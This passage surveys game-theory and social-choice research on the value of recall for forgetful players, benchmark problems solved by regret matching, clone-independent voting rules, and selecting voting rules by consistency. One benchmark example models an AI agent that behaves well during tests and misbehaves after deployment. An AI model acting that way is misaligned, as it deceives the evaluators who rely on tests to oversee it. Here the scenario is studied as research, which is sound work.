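These results assume that the player finds the optimal strategy. To cover players who get stuck in a worse EDT equilibrium, Berker and colleagues borrow from work on the price of anarchy, which compares the total welfare of selfish players with the best possible total. They treat one player's information sets as separate players with a common goal. A game is (*λ*, *μ*)-smooth if it has a reference strategy such that, whatever the player's current strategy, switching one information set at a time to the reference strategy gives, on average, at least *λ* times the optimal utility minus *μ* times the current utility. In an EDT equilibrium, no such switch improves utility, so the current utility must be at least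 *λ*/(1 + *μ*) of the optimum. The bound on the value of recall is then (1 + *μ*)/*λ* times the one above.

Some older results also apply to the value of recall. In security games, several defenders who cannot coordinate are equivalent to one forgetful defender. If all the targets are identical, a result by Jiang and colleagues (2013) implies that the largest possible value of recall in such games is between 4/3 and about 1.58.

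### Computing the value and rationing memory

Computing the value of recall is NP-hard under all of these equilibrium concepts, even with one player. For a single player who plays optimally, the utility with perfect recall is easy to compute, so the hard part is computing the utility with imperfect recall. For the worst EDT or CDT equilibrium, even approximating the value of recall within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

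A designer may be able to add only a little memory, for example when compressing a large game. Berker and colleagues show that choosing which information sets to split, when the number of splits is limited, is NP-hard even for someone who can look up the optimal utility of any one-player game in a single step. They prove it with a game in which chance picks an item, and the player sees it, forgets it and then has to name a three-item set that contains it, chosen from a given list. With 12 items, for example, three splits let the player distinguish four groups of items. The player can then win every time only if four sets on the list cover all 12 items without overlapping, and deciding whether such sets exist is a known NP-hard problem in general.

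The paper leaves open which games make memory harmful to everyone, how memory affects the players' total welfare, and whether the value of recall can guide game compression. For games with chance, it gives only an upper bound, not an exact formula that holds across all payoffs.

In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) give that formula for games without absentmindedness. They consider one decision-maker and any kind of added information, and ask how large the gain can be across all non-negative payoffs. Considering all such payoffs suits a privacy rule, for instance, which may be fixed before anyone knows what the system will be used for.

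Their formula comes from graph colouring. Each point in the graph is an outcome that the better-informed player wants to reach, and two points are connected if they require different actions at decision points that the less-informed player cannot tell apart. A single strategy of the less-informed player can reach only outcomes that are not connected to each other. If five equally valuable outcomes form a ring, for example, one strategy can reach at most two of them, so information is worth a factor of 5/2. The general version of this factor is the graph's fractional chromatic number, and the value of information is the largest such number among the graphs that the game generates.

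Computing the value of recall this way is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP. Computing the value of perfect information for a player who forgets nothing is only NP-complete, and the answer is always a whole number.

### From small examples to benchmarks

Researchers had mostly analysed forgetful players by hand, in games as small as the ones above. In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published a set of 61 larger problems, some with millions of decision points. The group included all of Berker's co-authors on the 2025 paper, but not Berker. The problems cover tests of AI agents in simulation, searches under privacy constraints, and randomly generated trees. One of the searches resembles Battleship, except that the player forgets every miss.

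In a simple simulation problem, an agent gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well, but 0 if it misbehaves in a test. It faces a test with probability 4/5 and, if it passes, a second test with the same probability. An agent that could recognise tests would pass them and then misbehave for 10. An agent that cannot recognise them does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 2.4.

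Finding the optimal strategy is impractical in large problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees an optimal answer when it finishes, finished on only 17 of the 61 problems. Tewolde and colleagues therefore looked for CDT equilibria, which are easier to compute. Their main finding is that regret matching, a family of methods previously used mostly for two-player games such as poker, usually finds these equilibria faster than standard gradient descent. Regret matching favours actions that would have done better so far, and has no step size to tune. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, the variant RM+ took 7 minutes, compared with 45 for gradient descent.

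RM+ also matched the best utility found by any method on 70% of the problems, against 44% for gradient descent. Its advantage over AMSGrad, a more sophisticated gradient method, was less clear. With the best of 27 settings for each problem, AMSGrad converged on 98% of the problems, compared with 90% for RM+, but matched the best utility on only 61%.

A CDT equilibrium can be far from optimal in theory. However, regret matching reached the optimum on all the simulation and search problems that Gurobi solved. It fell short on the three random problems that Gurobi solved, in one case reaching a utility of 0.50 when the optimum was 0.53.

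## Similar candidates and the choice of a voting rule

In 1934 Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost Oregon's Republican primary for governor to Joe Dunne, and then ran anyway as an independent.

| Charles Martin (Democrat) | Peter Zimmerman | Joe Dunne |
|---|---|---|
| 116,677 | 95,519 | 86,923 |

Martin won, although the two Republicans together had about 61% of these votes. Two of Berker's papers open with this election. He wrote *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) at Harvard with Sílvia Casacuberta, Christopher Ong and Isaac Robinson, and the same group wrote *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) with Vincent Conitzer and Edith Elkind.

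Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them with no other candidate between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone does not change whether a member of its group wins or whether any candidate outside the group wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this requirement in 1987. He recalled winning a grade-school election by nominating his opponent's best friend.

In the following election with twelve voters, a1 and a2 are clones:

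| 3 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a2 | b | c |
| a2 | a1 | c | a2 |
| b | b | a2 | a1 |
| c | c | a1 | b |

Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins, so b wins with four. If a2 withdraws, a1 wins with five. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers that candidate's votes to each voter's next choice. It eliminates a2, then c, then b, and elects a1. It also elects a1 if a2 withdraws.

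Clones can also help each other. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on a ballot. If 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a, then a wins by 62 points to 38. If a clone, b2, joins the race and every voter ranks b2 just below b, then a gets 124 points, but b gets 138 and wins.

### Making immunity visible

Single transferable vote is independent of clones because an eliminated clone's ballots pass to another clone as long as one remains, so the group's total stays the same. But a candidate who doesn't believe this may drop out to avoid hurting an ally. Even a candidate who believes it may drop out, because supporters who trust the rule less could blame them for a defeat.

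The economist Shengwu Li had studied a similar problem in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, but seeing why takes some hypothetical reasoning. If the price instead rises on a clock until one bidder is left, the outcome is the same, and bidders only have to decide whether the current price is still worth paying.

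In 2022, Berker and colleagues adapted this idea to voting. A rule is "obviously independent of clones" if it can be run as a "clocked election", which eliminates one candidate per round and in which clones never change the order in which the others are eliminated. In the example, single transferable vote eliminates a2, c and b, in that order. Crossing out a2 leaves c, b, which is also the order of elimination if a2 never runs. A clone could therefore withdraw during the count without forcing a restart.

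Without a safeguard, an organiser could secretly work out the final ranking and then pretend to eliminate candidates one by one from the bottom, so every rule that is independent of clones would meet the definition. Berker and colleagues therefore add an observer who can read all of the organiser's calculations so far but can do only a small, fixed number of steps alone. If the observer can name with certainty a remaining candidate who is bound to lose, the organiser has calculated too far ahead.

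Single transferable vote and Ranked Pairs, which Tideman devised to be independent of clones, both pass this test. Ranked Pairs accepts the results of head-to-head contests in order, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would form a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, a2 beats a1 and b beats c by 9 to 3, a1 and a2 each beat b by 8 to 4, and c beats both a1 and a2 by 7 to 5. The rule skips the two 7–5 results, so a2 is the only candidate without an accepted defeat. A candidate's first accepted defeat counts as their elimination.

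The Schulze method fails. It compares two candidates by chains of head-to-head wins (X beats Y, who beats Z), and a chain is only as strong as its weakest win. The candidate with the stronger chain to the other ranks higher. These comparisons have no natural order, and the observer immediately learns from each one that somebody has lost. The proof uses "pseudo-clones", candidates who are not clones but have the same head-to-head results against everyone else. It shows that no procedure for the Schulze method can handle every case in which a pseudo-clone gets a real clone.

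### Which clone should win

In the example, single transferable vote elects a1, although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1. It eliminates a2 in the first round because only two voters rank a2 first. Independence of clones allows this because it concerns whether a member of the group wins, not which one.

In 1996, Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced a stricter requirement, composition consistency, apparently unaware of Tideman's work. A rule meets it if applying the rule directly gives the same winners as merging each group of clones into a single candidate, applying the rule, and then applying it again within the winning group. This must hold whichever clones are merged.

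In the example, the merged group has five first-place votes, b has four and c has three. After c is eliminated, the group beats b by 8 to 4. Within the group, a2 beats a1 by 9 to 3. Single transferable vote would therefore have to elect a2 to be composition-consistent.

The Schulze method fails for a different reason. In an election with fifteen voters, b and c are clones, and b beats c by 8 to 7. But b also beats a, a beats d, and d beats c, all by larger margins. An equally strong chain runs from c through a and d to b. The Schulze method declares b and c joint winners because of their results against a and d, although b beat c directly.

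Berker and colleagues proved in 2025 that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones, then checked which known rules meet the stricter requirement of composition consistency. The table shows most of their results.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No |
| Single transferable vote | Yes | No |
| Schulze method | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle (drops the weakest win in every circle of wins) | Yes | No |
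| Ranked Pairs, all ways of breaking ties | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs, one fixed voter breaks ties | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, anyone who wins with some voter breaking ties | Yes | No |
| Uncovered Set (Gillies's version) | Yes | Yes |

The 2022 paper assumed that ties do not occur, but ties make a large difference to Ranked Pairs. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. Candidate a wins if the first voter breaks ties, and c wins if the second does. The version that elects anyone who wins when some voter breaks ties therefore elects a and c but not b. But if you merge a and b, the group ties with c, and a and b tie inside the group, so all three should win.

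The two rules that pass both tests have serious drawbacks. Letting one fixed voter break ties gives that voter more say than the others, and the Uncovered Set produces a single winner only if a candidate beats every rival head to head.

Berker and colleagues therefore show how to repair almost any rule. Their method arranges the groups of clones in a tree, with smaller groups inside larger ones. It applies the original rule to the top-level groups as if they were candidates, moves into the winning group, and repeats until it reaches a single candidate. In the twelve-voter election, the repaired version of single transferable vote first picks the group of a1 and a2, then a2.

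Groups of clones can also overlap. If every voter ranks a, b, c, d in that order or in reverse, then a and b are clones, and so are b and c. Here the method applies the rule to the first two candidates in the more common order. If the first wins, the method chooses the first candidate in that order; if the second wins, it chooses the last; and if they tie, it keeps all the candidates.

The repair changes nothing if there are no clones or if the rule is already composition-consistent. It preserves equal treatment of voters, the election of any candidate who beats all others head to head, and the property of always naming one winner. It does not fully preserve monotonicity, which requires that moving a winner up on some ballots never makes that candidate lose. Changing a ballot can break up a group of clones, so Berker and colleagues guarantee monotonicity only for changes that leave the groups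 intact.

The repair works for rules that pick winners. But Berker and his coauthors prove that no rule that produces a whole ranking, or several tied rankings, can both be composition-consistent and treat all voters equally, unless the number of voters is always odd.

### Should a candidate run?

Berker and colleagues model the decision to run as a game between candidates, and assume that each candidate wants the winner to be as close to them as possible. The distance between two candidates is the size of the smallest group of clones containing both, minus one. In the twelve-voter election, a2 is at distance 1 from a1 and 3 from b. Under plurality, a2 would rather drop out, because a1 then wins instead of b.

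Under any rule that is independent of clones, running is a dominant strategy, meaning that a candidate does at least as well by running as by dropping out, whatever the others do. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton showed in 2001 that, without any restriction on what candidates want, only dictatorship by one voter both elects any candidate whom all voters rank first and ensures that nobody gains by withdrawing from a full field.

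Li calls a dominant strategy obvious only if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. Suppose a1 has to decide whether to run under single transferable vote without knowing who else will run. If a1 runs and b drops out, c could win. If a1 drops out, a2 could win, which a1 would prefer. Running is still the dominant strategy, but a1 has to compare the cases one by one to see this.

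With a composition-consistent rule, the organiser can wait until the group has won before asking a1 whether to run. At that point, a2 wins if a1 drops out, and either a1 or a2 wins if a1 runs. If a party's candidates are clones, it could put only its name on the ballot and hold a primary after winning, with the same result as if all of them had been on the ballot. In the United States, major parties still hold primaries before the few elections that use single transferable vote.

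The two papers therefore use "obvious" in different senses. The 2022 definition is about an observer who watches the count and checks that clones do not affect the other candidates. Which clone survives doesn't matter, so single transferable vote meets the definition. The 2025 account is about a candidate deciding whether to run, and it relies on choosing the group of clones before choosing among its members. A footnote in the 2025 paper describes the earlier definition as identical to composition consistency, but this cannot be right, since single transferable vote meets that definition but is not composition consistent.

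### Near-copies and AI models

Two candidates can be clones without being alike, as when every voter ranks two extremists from opposite ends of politics at the bottom. Perfect clones are unlikely in elections with many voters. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) finds that with four or more candidates, none of the well-known clone-independent rules is guaranteed to be independent of near-clones, however close they are to perfect clones. But in data from Scottish local elections, deliberation experiments and figure skating, removing one of two candidates changed the outcome less often the closer the two were to being clones, especially under those rules.

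Berker and colleagues expect clones to be more common when the candidates are AI models or their outputs. On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, a developer can enter a second version of a model that has had slightly more training. If benchmark tests serve as the voters, they are likely to rank variants of one model close together.

Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Standard versions implicitly use the Borda count, so near-copies of an answer can affect the result. Berker and colleagues cite work by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) on making these algorithms more robust to clones. Delemazure describes the approximate clones in that work as alternatives with similar features.

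### Letting the votes choose the rule

Clones are only one consideration in choosing a voting rule, and theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others show that no rule can have every desirable property. Asking voters is not much help, because they tend to prefer rules that favour their own candidate. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a rule picking rule: a function that takes the votes and a list of acceptable voting rules and says which rule to use. Theirs is called Aggregation by Consistency:

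1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each acceptable rule to both groups, and count the pairs of candidates that its two rankings put in a different order.
3. Choose the rule with the fewest disagreements, averaged over many splits.

Suppose there are 300 voters, and 100 hold each of the three rankings below. The acceptable rules are plurality and veto, which ranks candidates by how few voters put them last. One random split might look like this:

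| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Voters ranking a, b, c | 52 | 48 |
| Voters ranking a, c, b | 49 | 51 |
| Voters ranking b, c, a | 47 | 53 |
| **Plurality result** | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| **Veto result** | a, b, c | c, b, a |

Each candidate is last on exactly 100 ballots, so a candidate with fewer last places than another in one group must have more in the other group. Veto therefore produces opposite rankings in the two groups, and the method chooses plurality.

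A rule that ignored the votes and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by accepting only those that treat all candidates alike. A rule that always declares a tie meets this requirement, so the researchers count every tied pair as half a disagreement, which makes that rule no better than ranking the candidates at random.

### What the method guarantees

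Aggregation by Consistency has two properties that Berker and colleagues consider natural. Reversing every voter's ranking also reverses the scoring rule the method selects, so plurality becomes veto. If everything below first place is evenly scrambled and the electorate is large enough, the method selects plurality, which ignores the scrambled places.

Methods that choose the rule with the highest total utility for voters always fail the second test. In the full scrambled election, all rules that give points for each place produce the same ranking and so the same utility. The rules differ only when the voters are split, because noise then affects the rules that use the lower places.

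The method has two flaws. It may choose the same rule for two electorates but a different one when they vote together. Moving a candidate up on some ballots may also make the method switch to a rule that ranks that candidate lower. Berker and colleagues prove that any method that treats voters equally and avoids these flaws must give up at least one of the properties above. In their experiments, both flaws were rare.

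Finding the most consistent rule can be NP-hard. Even for a single split, it is NP-complete to decide whether some way of assigning points to places would make the two groups agree completely. If there are only a few rules and they are easy to compute, one can try them all. There are infinitely many scoring rules, so Berker and colleagues use a search that gives good but not guaranteed results, usually with ten random splits.

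### Telescopes, racing and city elections

They first tested the method on artificial data with a known true ranking. For each of the two statistical models they tried, the rule that statisticians would choose was the most consistent and came closest to the true ranking.

For real data, they used reviews of 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight scores. Averaging the scores led to disagreement on 36.4% of pairs, compared with 37.1% for the median, 40.9% for the highest score and 44.4% for the lowest. Reviewers sometimes give priority to a proposal with one enthusiastic supporter, which resembles using the highest score. But even averaging is not very consistent, since random rankings would disagree on about 50% of pairs.

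For another telescope, the ALMA array in Chile, astronomers had considered dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before applying the Borda count. Dropping these ranks made the results less consistent.

Formula One changed its points system in 2003 and again in 2010. The 2003 change raised second place from 6 points to 8, with 10 for a win. Treating each race as a voter, Berker and colleagues found that both changes increased consistency. The newer systems also did better than the Borda count.

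They also studied 25 American city elections from 2008 to 2012, with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. All used instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of single transferable vote. In 21 of them, at least one rule produced no disagreement, though it was not always the same rule. Instant-runoff voting was sometimes the least consistent. However, this comparison covers the whole ranking, and a city electing a mayor may need only the winner.

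An implementation of the method was one of four winners of a computational social choice competition at IJCAI 2024. The organisers scored entries partly with a utility function announced in advance. The method achieved 99.71% of the utility of a rival designed to maximise this function, although Berker's team had not tuned it to do so. It is hard to judge from this figure alone how demanding the test was, since other sensible rules might have come close too.

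### Is a consistent rule a good one?

Berker and colleagues give several reasons to value consistency. Organisers of scientific conferences already treat it as a sign of quality: when the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two panels review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted ones. There is also a statistical argument. If *X* and *X′* are independent estimates from the same process, then

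*variance of X = ½ × the expected value of (X − X′)².*

Among estimates that are right on average, the most consistent is therefore the most accurate.

The same concern arises with human feedback for AI, where a few evaluators represent society. A more consistent rule makes the resulting model depend less on who the evaluators are. The conference abstract of *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* begins with the development and evaluation of AI agents. In slides for the talk, Berker and colleagues also suggest keeping the chosen rule for later votes, which would make it harder for anyone to change the rules to their own advantage.

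The statistical argument is weaker for voting, because treating candidates and voters equally does not make a rule right on average. In Oregon, Martin led Zimmerman by more than 21,000 votes, and Zimmerman led Dunne by more than 8,000. Almost any random half of the ballots would have given the same order, so plurality would have been almost perfectly consistent even though Zimmerman and Dunne split the Republican vote.

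One remedy is to allow only rules with the desired properties. Berker and colleagues prove that the whole procedure then has some of these properties too, such as electing any candidate who beats all others head to head. They do not list independence of clones among the properties that carry over, and adding a clone might change which of the allowed rules the procedure chooses. Voters might also change their rankings to influence that choice, a problem Berker and colleagues leave to future work.
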